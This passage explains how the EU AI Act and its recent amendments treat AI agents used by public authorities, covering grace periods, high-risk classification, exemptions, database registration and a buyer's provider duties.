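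The amendments clarify the grace period for systems already on the market when the rules start (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the grace period ends early if the system's design changes significantly, and systems meant for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that buys an agent in 2027 might therefore operate it for some time without registering it. But agents change often, so a provider may find it hard to argue for years that the design hasn't changed significantly.

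The Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of AI clearly includes them because it covers systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The risk category depends on how a system is used, so the benefits agent would be high-risk in an EU country.

A provider can still claim an exemption for AI that only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. An agent that just files documents could plausibly qualify. The full benefits agent probably would not, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and the agent uses each applicant's income and household to assess her case.

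The European Commission wanted to end registration for systems that providers exempt in this way, according to Cooley. Lawmakers kept the duty (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*), though providers will have to give less information (Lewis Silkin (2026)). Keeping it was the right decision, because journalists might otherwise never learn which exemptions companies have claimed. If a company claims that its agent does only clerical work, a journalist can find the entry and compare the claim with what the agent does.

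The database leaves out some sensitive uses and hides others from the public. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police, migration and border authorities must register their high-risk systems, but in a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. This is better than a complete exemption because an official outside the police can at least check the list.

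Residents would also learn less about an agent from the public entries than they could from a good city register. A public authority identifies itself, links to the provider's entry and summarizes its assessments of the effects on rights and data protection. Two offices that had given the same agent different permissions would link to the same product description. A European city would therefore still need a local entry that lists what its version of the agent may read, change and send.

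Changing those permissions can give the buyer the legal duties of a provider. Under the Act, this happens when an organisation changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a town might buy an exempt agent that files documents and later connect it to income data to check who is eligible for support. The town would then be responsible for the technical documentation, the risk management and the provider's entry in the database, even though it didn't build the product.
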